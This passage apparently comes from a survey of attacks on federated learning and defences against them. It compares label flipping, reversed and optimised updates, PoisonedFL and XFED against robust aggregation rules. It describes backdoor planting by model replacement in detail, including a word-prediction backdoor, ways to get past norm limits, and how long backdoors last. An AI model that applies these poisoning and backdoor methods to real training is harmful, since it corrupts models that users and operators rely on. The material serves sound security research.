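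| Data | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even (β = 5) | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Fairly even (β = 5) | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Uneven (β = 0.1) | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven (β = 0.01) | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
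| Very uneven (β = 0.01) | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With very uneven data, the mean was the most accurate rule, although label flipping lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, at least as large a drop as any other rule's. The trimmed mean lost only 7.5 points to the attack, but it was less accurate overall because it had already lost more than 14 points by discarding honest updates. The mean did better in this test because it kept the honest workers' rare data, not because it resisted the false labels better.

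With β = 0.1 and all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean if the data are heterogeneous enough, but these results suggest that a server would need to know quite precisely how heterogeneous the data are. The recommendation also depends on every worker following the protocol.

### Performance on new data

Boudou and colleagues study generalisation error, the difference between a model's average loss on the honest workers' training examples and on new data from the same sources. They bound it using uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. If the loss can change by at most ε, the expected generalisation error is also at most ε.

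The main results concern an aggregation rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of n − f updates, the server measures the variance in the direction where the updates vary most. It then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. SMEA has optimal guarantees for training loss, but a direct search is impractical for large systems. With 100 workers and f = 10, the server would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

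For convex losses with bounded gradients, Boudou and colleagues prove that corrupted data add a term of order f/(n − f) to the sensitivity. They also give an example that reaches this order, so the result can be improved by at most a constant factor. If workers can send arbitrary updates and f is at least n/3, the added term can be of order √(f/(n − 2f)) or larger. The table compares the two terms for 15 workers, without constant factors.

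| Byzantine workers | Corrupted data | Arbitrary updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The term for corrupted data never exceeds 1, because f is below n/2. When f is close to n/2, the term for arbitrary updates grows with the number of workers, and its ratio to the term for corrupted data exceeds √n/2. Both terms are large compared with the sensitivity of training without attackers, which is of order 0.0001 if the workers hold 10,000 examples in total.

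The proof for arbitrary updates relies on two things that a worker with corrupted data cannot do. One is sending a gradient longer than C, the assumed maximum length of gradients computed on either honest or corrupted data. Suppose five honest workers send C, five send −C, and five Byzantine workers send 2C. SMEA then selects the Byzantine workers and the honest workers who sent C, because the variance of this group is C²/4, compared with C² for the ten honest workers. The group's average is 1.5C, which is larger than any honest gradient.

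The Byzantine workers also watch the honest updates and switch to sending an enormous value if one honest training example changes. SMEA rejects this value and averages the gradients of the ten honest workers, which almost cancel out. A single training example therefore determines whether the model moves by 1.5C times the step size in every round or barely moves. A worker with corrupted data must choose its dataset before training, so it cannot react this way.

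Corrupted data can still make SMEA unstable. With three workers and f = 1, SMEA averages the two closest gradients. If the workers send 0, −C and slightly less than C, it averages 0 and the positive value. A small change in the first worker's data can move its gradient closer to −C, and the model then moves in the opposite direction.

No one has proved such a gap when f is below n/3. Boudou and colleagues' best lower bound for arbitrary updates is of order f/(n − 2f), which in this range is within a factor of two of f/(n − f). They conjecture that this bound cannot be improved for gradient descent with SMEA. In the example above, the Byzantine workers could form a group with honest workers from one side only. When f is below n/3, any group of n − f workers that contains them must include honest workers from both sides. This increases the group's variance, so the Byzantine workers have to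 send smaller values to avoid rejection.

Boudou and colleagues also simulated their constructed example with 15 workers and between one and seven attackers. Arbitrary updates caused a larger generalisation error than the worst corrupted data in every case. It remains open whether the difference is only a constant factor when fewer than a third of the workers are attackers.

### How the results fit together

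The four results limit different quantities. The table leaves out constant factors and terms that vanish with long training.

| Source | Quantity | Corrupted data | Arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Shared models that the attacker can reach | Same targets | Same targets, if the vectors settle |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Excess loss | δζ²/μ | δζ²/μ |
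| Peng and colleagues | Squared length of the honest mean gradient | δ²A² with the mean, ρ²ξ² with a robust rule | No limit with the mean |
| Boudou and colleagues | Sensitivity to one training example | f/(n − f) | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) if f ≥ n/3 |

The second and third rows are consistent, even though the 2024 lower bound is proportional to δ and Peng and colleagues give the mean an error proportional to δ², which is much smaller if few workers are poisoned. The bounds can be close because ζ² is an average over honest workers, while ξ² is a maximum. In the example with eight honest zeros and an honest 3, ζ² is 0.89, but ξ² is 7.1 because it depends only on the most unusual worker. Therefore δζ² is 0.089 and δ²ξ² is 0.071, so the two bounds nearly agree.

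The proofs differ in their assumptions about poisoned gradients. The 2024 proof allows a poisoned worker any data, including extreme inputs, so it puts no limit on the worker's gradient. Peng and colleagues assume a limit A on these gradients, and their case for the mean fails without it. Boudou and colleagues also assume that gradients from corrupted data have a limited length. By contrast, in the 2022 personalised system with the squared penalty, a worker with ordinary-looking data can send a vector of any length, because its update depends on its whole trained model.

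Boudou and colleagues explain why a gap between the two attacks appears for new data but not for the excess loss. Bounding the excess loss requires a good enough estimate of the honest gradient in each round, and in the worst case corrupted data spoil this estimate as badly as arbitrary vectors do. Stability analysis instead compares two whole training runs that differ in one example. Gradients from a fixed corrupted dataset change only gradually as the model changes, so the two runs stay closer together than they might under arbitrary vectors, which can be unrelated between the runs.

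The two papers also differ in their assumptions about data. In the main 2024 results, honest workers draw a new example in every round, so there is no fixed training set for the model to overfit. Boudou and colleagues assume that each worker has a fixed dataset, as a hospital would.

If the gap matters in practice, one remedy is to force workers to compute their updates correctly. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way for a worker to show that it computed its update from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Such a proof can also show that the inputs lie within a permitted range. A Byzantine worker could then only corrupt its data. For softmax regression, bounding the inputs also bounds the gradients, which is the condition Peng and colleagues need for the mean.

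## Simulated attacks meant to ruin the model

Simulations measure how much particular attacks damage a particular model, whereas proofs bound the damage from the worst possible attacker. Researchers usually split a public dataset among simulated workers, let some misbehave throughout training, and compare the final test accuracy with that of a run without attackers. In most tests, label flipping does the least damage. Large reversed updates ruin a model trained by averaging the workers' updates, and attackers who plan around a robust aggregation rule can often ruin a model trained with that rule too.

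### Attacks built around one aggregation rule

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of how to defeat robust rules by altering what workers send. The attacker works out which way an honest round would move each parameter, then sends false models that push the shared model as far as possible the other way. An attacker with full knowledge sees every worker's model, while one with partial knowledge sees only the models of the workers it controls and has to estimate the direction. In one test with the trimmed mean and 100 workers, the partial-knowledge attacker estimated the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters.

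In the main experiments, 20 of 100 workers were malicious and each worker took one gradient step per round. The data were moderately heterogeneous. On MNIST, for example, half of each digit's images went to one group of ten workers. The table gives the test error of a neural network on MNIST, in per cent.

| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Label flipping | Optimised, partial knowledge | Optimised, full knowledge |
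|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

The optimised attack raised Krum's error from 11% to 75% without access to any honest worker's data, while flipping every label on the same 20 workers had no harmful effect. Krum probably did worst because it selects a single worker's model, so if it selects a false one, that model replaces the shared model entirely. The median and the trimmed mean instead combine values from many workers. Krum was also the least accurate rule without an attack, with an error of 11% compared with 4% for the mean.

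Label flipping raised the median's error by ten points, but the increase depended on when training stopped. When Fang and colleagues let the server keep the model with the lowest test error instead of the last one, the median's error under label flipping was 6%, the same as without an attack. The optimised attack with partial knowledge still raised the median's error to 11%, and Krum's error was still 69%.

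Label flipping was more harmful on a set of tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer. It raised the trimmed mean's error from 17% to 37% and Krum's from 29% to 43%, but left the median's at 17%. The optimised attack with partial knowledge raised the three errors to 69%, 73% and 57% respectively. On breast cancer records, label flipping raised Krum's error from 3% to 14%, nearly as much as the optimised attack, which raised it to 17%. That dataset is tiny, however, with fewer than five training records per worker and only 114 test records.

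Fang and colleagues tried a more elaborate kind of data poisoning, using an existing method that searches for the training examples that will do the most harm. The method took ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples for a training set of 6,000, and it had limited success against the robust rules.

### Small deviations

Baruch and colleagues showed that malicious workers can defeat a robust rule if they all shift every parameter in the same way, by amounts small enough to pass as normal variation among honest workers.

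Baruch and colleagues first tested how large a shift would matter by making every worker shift every parameter, with the mean as the aggregation rule. They measured the shift in standard deviations of the honest values. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, in per cent.

| Dataset | No shift | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

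They then tested the attack with 51 workers who held similar data. One of the rules tested, Bulyan, uses Krum to select a set of updates and then takes a version of their trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the workers were malicious and shifted their parameters by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain mean. These must be relative losses, because accuracy started below 60%, so final accuracy was about 20%, 29%, 33% and 43%, respectively.

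Krum's result is almost the same as the table's 20.9% for a shift by every worker, as one would expect if Krum chose a malicious update in nearly every round. The mean did best because it diluted the shift. If a fifth of the workers shift by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

On MNIST, with 12 malicious workers and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the mean again did best and Krum worst. The mean is still unsafe, because a single large vector can ruin it. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule could have one malicious worker send such a vector and the others send small deviations.

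### The reply from momentum

The attack works because gradient noise hides it, and momentum removes much of that noise. In the version by Karimireddy and colleagues, each honest worker sends the following in place of its latest gradient gᵢ:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t − 1)

The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives a longer memory. If the noise in different rounds is independent with standard deviation σ, and the model changes slowly, the noise in mᵢ settles at a standard deviation of

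σ · √((1 − β)/(1 + β))

This standard deviation is 0.23σ for β = 0.9 and 0.07σ for β = 0.99. An attacker who wants to stay within 1.5 standard deviations of the honest mean can then shift a parameter by only 0.34σ or 0.11σ, respectively. Before, the limit was 1.5σ, but a shift that large would now stand out.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the gradient is of order

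√(σ² · (1/n + δ) / T)

after T rounds. It approaches zero as training continues, whereas rules without memory can leave a permanent error. The proof requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. If the Byzantine workers can change from round to round, no method can guarantee convergence to the best model. Momentum is also of little use with phones that take part only once.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers that held similar data. Five workers were Byzantine, or 11 when the attack was inner-product manipulation. They also tested label flipping, sign flipping and small deviations. Momentum generally helped all five robust aggregation rules they tested, most of all against small deviations and inner-product manipulation. Centred clipping gave the best results in almost every case and came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

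Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in their 2022 paper on momentum, with 7,560 training runs. Five of the 15 workers on MNIST and five of the 25 on CIFAR-10 were Byzantine, and all honest workers again held similar data. With β = 0.99, the rules they had proved resilient, including the median and the trimmed mean, came close to the accuracy reached without an attack under label flipping, sign flipping, small deviations and inner-product manipulation. Without momentum, small deviations could seriously damage training under the same rules.

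The two groups disagree about centred clipping. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a β of 0.99 clearly protected it from small deviations but made it drastically worse against label flipping. It did better with β = 0.9. The length limit may explain some of the disagreement, because the right limit depends on how noisy the updates are, and momentum changes the noise. Karimireddy and colleagues adjusted the limit according to β. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that a server would have to know the noise level in advance to set the limit properly.

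Neither group tested this defence on heterogeneous data, where averaging over time does not help in the same way. If a worker has only pictures of cats, its average gradient still differs from the other workers' after a thousand rounds. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, three of them malicious. When workers held similar data, robust rules did well with momentum, several local steps and nearest-neighbour mixing. With very uneven data, neither momentum nor local steps consistently helped, and the established rules often did no better than guessing in the worst case.

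Real attackers might also use different methods at the same time. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) simulates this with 25 workers and six attacks, including label flipping, small deviations and inner-product manipulation. One worker used each attack in some runs and two did in others, so six or 12 workers were Byzantine. Every rule lost accuracy as the data became more heterogeneous, and all the robust rules did worse with 12 attackers than with six.

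### Flipped labels, reversed gradients and optimised attacks compared

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of these attacks. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with evenly and unevenly distributed data, and with either one gradient step or several local passes per round, for 2,040 combinations in total. The table gives the single-step test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the defences. "Min-Sum" is an optimised attack that keeps a false update about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

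| Attack | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Label flipping (targeted) | 94.4 | 91.1 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| Sign flipping | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 67.3 | 42.1 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| Small deviations | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
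| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |

The much simpler sign flipping attack did more damage on average than most of the optimised attacks. But averaging over many defences favours crude attacks, because they make the model collapse completely wherever a defence fails to reject them. Optimised attacks sacrifice some strength to get past stricter defences. They did better on unevenly distributed MNIST data, where honest updates differ more from each other, so a false update can deviate further without standing out.

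The figures for label flipping are not directly comparable with the rest. Zhang and colleagues used a targeted version that changes labels to a chosen class, and they poisoned only about a third of the data on each malicious worker. The small effect is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a full label flip would do.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on the update did less damage when workers trained for several local passes than when they took a single step, and they attribute this to the training method. But 24 of the 50 workers appear to have been malicious in the single-step tests, compared with only four of 20 in the others. The larger share of attackers could therefore account for much of the difference.

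*FedReason* (2026) compares sign flipping and label flipping more directly, with three malicious workers out of ten in both cases. It introduces a defence in which a language model decides how to combine the updates. It also tests FLTrust, a rule in which the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the server's own. Accuracy was about 87.8% without an attack. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent.

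| Rule | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Chance level | 78.9 |
| Median and trimmed mean | 51–57 | 71–72 |
| Krum | 51–57 | 52.7 |
| FLTrust | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FedReason | 85.2 | 84.9 |

The mean kept most of its accuracy under label flipping and did better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, as it did in the experiments by Peng and colleagues on very uneven data. Sign flipping reduced its accuracy to chance. Unscaled single-step sign flipping by three workers in ten would only shorten the average step to 40% of its normal length, so the reversed updates must have been unusually long. *FedReason* describes them as large enough to dominate the average, so the test compares label flipping with a scaled form of sign flipping.

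In these comparisons, label flipping is usually the mildest of the three kinds of attack, but the order of the other two varies. Sending a long reversed update takes the least work to ruin the mean. An optimised attack can do more damage against Krum or the trimmed mean, but it takes more work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as much computing time per round as ordinary training.

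In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, individual defences did worse than the proofs might suggest. On evenly divided MNIST with single gradient steps, average accuracy under attacks on the update was 71.2% with the mean, which offers no defence, 70.4% with Krum, 72.6% with the trimmed mean and 91.9% with the median. On uneven data, the figures were 47.0%, 45.5%, 39.8% and 52.3%. Averaged over these attacks, Krum and the trimmed mean thus gave little or no improvement over having no defence.

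FLTrust kept 95.4% on even data and 88.3% on uneven data. Kritharakis and colleagues also give the server a trusted dataset, and their method clearly outperformed the mean, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum under label flipping, sign flipping and added noise. It can work with only one honest worker because the server no longer needs an honest majority to identify good updates.

### Attacks that keep one direction

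In their 2024 paper on multi-round consistency, Xie and colleagues measured how much attacks cancel themselves out, using the share of parameters that the attacker pushed in opposite directions in consecutive rounds. For the attack by Fang and colleagues on MNIST, this share was about 10% over roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and test error was high. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

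The PoisonedFL attack keeps pushing the shared model in one random direction, and pushes less if the server seems to be filtering it out. The attacker uses fake workers that have no real data. The attacker sees only successive versions of the shared model and does not know the defence or the honest updates.

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones on MNIST, with moderately heterogeneous data. The server selected a tenth of all workers in each round. For the attack by Fang and colleagues, Xie's team assumed that the attacker could see all the honest updates. The table gives the test error in per cent.

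| Rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack | Small deviations | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 88.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 75.3 |
| Norm bounding | 2.3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 90.3 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 88.7 |

With ten digits, guessing would give an error of 90%. Across five datasets and nine defences, PoisonedFL made the model about as bad as guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. Xie and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server looks for workers whose updates always have the same signs. But an attacker could avoid detection and lose little of the effect by randomly reversing a small part of the direction in each round.

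### Attackers who do not communicate

PoisonedFL needs many fake workers under one attacker's control. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider an attacker who infects real devices with malware and then leaves each one to act alone. The devices share a goal but exchange no information. Each computes an honest update and adds a harmful push. To avoid standing out, the device bases the size of the push on how much the shared model has been changing.

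They tested this attack on six datasets, usually with 20% of workers malicious and with similar data on all workers. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50 workers. The first column of figures shows accuracy without an attack, and the others show the drop in percentage points under each attack. Mouri and colleagues did not test the attack by Fang and colleagues on the last two rules. FLAME is a defence that groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise.

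| Rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Fang and colleagues' attack | Small deviations | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.5 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 38.9 | 62.4 |
| Median | 82.4 | 26.1 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 38.6 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6 | 21.9 | 12.6 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| FLAME | 84.3 | 67.5 | – | 62.2 | 8.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2 | 8.8 | – | 8.7 | 6.1 |

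Attackers who never communicated did about as much damage to the trimmed mean as coordinated ones, and did more damage to Multi-Krum than the attack by Fang and colleagues. A defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates may therefore miss a serious threat. The newer defence, FLAME, did not always do better than the old rules. It lost 67.5 points under XFED, while the median lost 26.1. Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 workers, with 500 taking part in each round. XFED was again the strongest attack in almost all cases except against FLTrust.

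Mouri and colleagues found PoisonedFL far less damaging to defended servers than its inventors, Xie and colleagues, did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Xie and colleagues found that the attack lowered accuracy by 75 points under the undefended mean, 62 under Multi-Krum and 72 under FLTrust. In one of their tests on the same dataset, Mouri and colleagues measured losses of 74, 4 and 3 points.

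Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Mouri and colleagues used 40 workers with similar data in that test, while Xie and colleagues used 1,440 with heterogeneous data and let only a tenth take part at a time. Mouri and colleagues also trained for only 250 rounds, while the runs that Xie and colleagues examined on MNIST were at least six times as long. An attack that works by accumulating small changes needs time. No experiment has varied these conditions one by one, so it is unclear which matters most.

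Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust if the server can obtain trusted data, and Multi-Krum if it can't and fewer than 20% of workers are malicious. But the trusted data have to resemble the workers' data. On a dataset of shopping records, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the mix of classes in the server's data became more biased. Collecting such data on the server may also defeat the purpose of federated learning.

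### How the set-up affects the results

Most of these experiments make between a sixth and a half of the workers malicious. Twenty percent of a million phones would be 200,000 devices, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller fractions realistic. Fang and colleagues' attack became effective on MNIST only when more than 10–15% of workers were malicious. When Zhang and colleagues raised the fraction from 10% to 48%, average accuracy on MNIST fell by a further 35% under sign flipping and 31% under Fang and colleagues' attack.

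Some attacks need fewer workers. Baruch and colleagues found that 5% of workers were enough to reduce Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a third. Mouri and colleagues report that XFED, also with 5%, could defeat several newer defences on MNIST, including FLAME.

An attacker's knowledge matters too, because an attack designed for one aggregation rule can be weak against another. Fang and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on MNIST. Their attack on Krum raised Krum's error from 14% to 70%, but the trimmed mean's only from 12% to 15% and the median's from 13% to 18%. Their attack on the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Attacks might therefore do less damage than the main results suggest if the server keeps its rule secret, although PoisonedFL and XFED do not depend on knowing the rule.

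Simulations can also make defense unrealistically easy. Fang and colleagues assume that the server knows exactly how many workers are malicious and sets its aggregation rule accordingly. A real server would have to guess this number, and could discard too many honest updates or too few malicious ones.

The choice of dataset can change which attack looks strongest. In Zhang and colleagues' table, small deviations reduced accuracy on uneven MNIST from 93.7% to 31.6%, but on uneven CIFAR-10 only from 63.0% to 57.7%. In the experiments by Baruch and colleagues, the same attack did far more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Both datasets consist of small images in ten classes, so results on them are weak evidence of how an attack would affect a keyboard model trained on text or a medical model trained on scans.

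### Fine-tuning a language model

*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) extends the experiments to text. In its tests, workers fine-tune RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, by training it further for a particular task. The method estimates slopes from changes in the loss instead of computing full gradients, so workers send much less data. The server combines the results with the trimmed mean.

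The worst of the tested attacks lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on judging whether film reviews are positive, and by 7–8 points on both classifying questions by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attacks on the review task included inner-product manipulation.

These losses are much smaller than those in many of the image experiments. Fine-tuning may be easier to protect because the model already has most of what it needs and has less to learn from the workers. The unusual training method may also limit what a Byzantine worker can do, since a worker that reports only changes in the loss cannot freely choose every parameter of its update. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. RoBERTa-large is also far smaller than current language models.

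## Experiments that steer the model to a chosen result

An attacker who wants to ruin a model can accept almost any bad outcome. One who wants a particular error needs the rest of training to go well. This attacker looks for parameters w* that keep the following sum low:

(loss on ordinary examples) + c · (loss on chosen examples with the attacker's labels)

The factor c sets the weight of the second part. The attacker tries to move the shared model close to w*. Honest workers help by keeping the first part low, so the attacker benefits when the model converges.

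### Relabelling one class as another

In the simplest attack of this kind, each malicious worker relabels all its examples of one class, the source, as another class, the target. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). There were 50 workers with similar data, and the server averaged the models of five of them in each of 200 rounds. They measured recall on the source class, the share of its test images that the model still recognises.

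The table shows what happened when malicious workers relabelled dogs as cats. The last column comes from a calculation explained below.

| Malicious workers | Recall lost on dogs (percentage points) | Clean probability needed to remain "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 0.83 |

With 40% of workers malicious, the model recognised no dogs, yet overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so losing them would by itself lower accuracy by 6.9 points. Gains on cats probably offset part of this loss, since a model that answers "cat" more often also gets more cats right. In a separate comparison with 10% malicious workers, recall fell by 6.1 points on dogs and rose by 3.0 on cats, while the other eight classes together changed by less than 0.2 points.

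The earlier derivation for flipped labels implied that a minority of flippers cannot change the model's answer if the classes are easy to separate, but dogs and cats are harder to tell apart. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and clean training would give an image probability p of being a dog. If a fraction δ of workers relabel dogs as cats, the probability of "dog" falls to (1 − δ)p, and the answer remains "dog" only if p is above 1/(2(1 − δ)). As δ grows, the model classifies more of the ambiguous dog images as cats.

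This explains a gradual decline, but not why the model misclassified every dog when 40% of workers flipped labels. Random selection may have contributed, because at least three of the five selected workers would be flippers in 31% of rounds. The calculation also suggests that classes the model already confuses should be the easiest to attack, but Tolpegin and colleagues did not find this. Without an attack, their model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds often did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats.

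The attack's effect depended heavily on when the malicious workers took part. When they took part only before round 75, recall on the source class dropped but soon recovered, and the final model was about as good as one trained without an attack. When they took part only from round 75 onwards, recall swung from round to round with the number of malicious workers selected. On average, final recall was 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST if the last round included a malicious worker than if it did not. An attacker could exploit this by keeping its devices available when honest phones are not, for example during the day, when few phones are charging.

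### Replacing the averaged model

Flipped labels have limited force because the server averages each bad update with honest ones. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how a single worker can undo the averaging. Suppose there are n workers in total and the server selects k of them. Each sends uᵢ, the difference between its trained model and the shared model wₜ, and the server computes

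wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/n) · (u₁ + … + uₖ)

where η is now the server's learning rate. If η = n/k, this is the plain mean. To make the next model equal to w*, the last worker must send

uₖ = (n/η) · (w* − wₜ) − (u₁ + … + uₖ₋₁)

The second term requires knowledge of every other update, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one worker can control the mean. But suppose the attacker leaves that term out and sends only (n/η) · (w* − wₜ). The next model is then

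wₜ₊₁ = w* + (η/n) · (u₁ + … + uₖ₋₁)

The attacker misses its target by the step that the honest workers contribute in that round. Near convergence, the honest updates mostly reflect quirks in each worker's own data and nearly cancel, so the miss is small. For example, suppose n/η is 100 and the attacker wants to move a parameter from 3 to 7. It sends 100 × (7 − 3) = 400. If the honest updates add up to 0.5, the parameter becomes 7.005. Early in training, they might add up to 100, and the parameter would become 8.

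To find w*, the attacker starts from wₜ and trains on batches that mix ordinary and backdoor examples, so that the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs. A low learning rate keeps w* close to wₜ, so the update the attacker has to send has a smaller norm.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on two tasks, with n/η at about 100 in both. In the first, 100 workers trained a model on CIFAR-10, with ten selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a striped wall behind them, as birds. In the second, the model learned to predict the next word in posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

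A single malicious update, scaled up before it was sent, raised accuracy on the backdoor examples to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. Training on the same examples without scaling had no such effect. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the workers did as well as one who controlled 20% but could only poison their data. On word prediction, eight workers were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many workers data poisoning would need, 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.

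The image test was narrow because its 1,000 backdoor images were rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs. Scaling may matter less in other settings. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied malicious models' weights by 5 and by 10, which raised backdoor success only slightly and lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Where replacement fails

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a training run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after about round 1,000 tended to last. Early on, the model is still learning patterns common to all workers, so honest updates point the same way and overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor.

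Norm bounding is a second obstacle. With a limit of τ, one worker can move the model by no more than ητ/n, however much it scales. Covering the whole distance to w* takes at least

(n/η) · ‖w* − wₜ‖ / τ

malicious updates, and if the attacker spreads them over several rounds, honest workers push back in between.

The attack can still work when update lengths are limited and some noise is added, if enough workers are malicious. In a test with 1,000 workers per round, 5% of them malicious, the backdoor remained effective for some trigger sentences. With update length limited to 15, the 50 malicious workers could move the mean by at most 0.75. Five of the ten trigger sentences needed longer updates than the limit allowed. Stricter limits and more noise stopped the attack but also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

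The required length of the scaled update depends on the error the attacker chooses. Teaching the model to answer "palatable" instead of the more common "delicious" raised the length from 53 to 90. Changing "is" in the trigger to the rarer "tastes" lowered it from 53 to 27. An attacker facing a length limit would therefore prefer a rare trigger and a common answer.

Krum, a robust aggregation rule, made the attack easier. It does not average updates, so the attacker can submit a backdoored model close to the shared one without scaling it. The median, another robust rule, protects against model replacement, but it lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% when nobody was attacking.

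### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker leaves, honest updates may gradually remove the backdoor. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) call this absorption in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*. They define a backdoor's absorption lifespan π as the number of honest steps for which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold.

In Seddik and colleagues' model, one malicious step fully restores a backdoor that honest steps have begun to remove. If 1% of steps are malicious and removing the backdoor takes 101 consecutive honest steps, the chance that 101 steps in a row are all honest is only 36%. Even infrequent malicious steps can therefore maintain a fairly durable backdoor. Seddik and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of success still falls to zero if the model's owner also verifies some steps and penalises the trainers it catches. In their experiments,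 verifying 10% of steps substantially suppressed backdoors. However, they study training in which one participant at a time updates the whole model, without averaging, and they assume that the attacker does not know when training will end.

Backdoors from recent attacks on federated learning last much longer. *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional backdoors fade within 100–200 rounds, while its own still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker. The attacker makes the network's internal representation of triggered images resemble that of the target class, rather than training the model to link a trigger directly to a label. The backdoor therefore becomes part of what the model uses for ordinary images.

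In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious workers left after 400 rounds of training on uneven CIFAR-10 data under the FLAME defence. The new backdoor stayed effective, while two older ones gradually became less effective. *DOPA* (2025) reports that a single malicious worker had a success rate near 100% throughout 2,000 rounds under some defences, and that its attack worked for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean.

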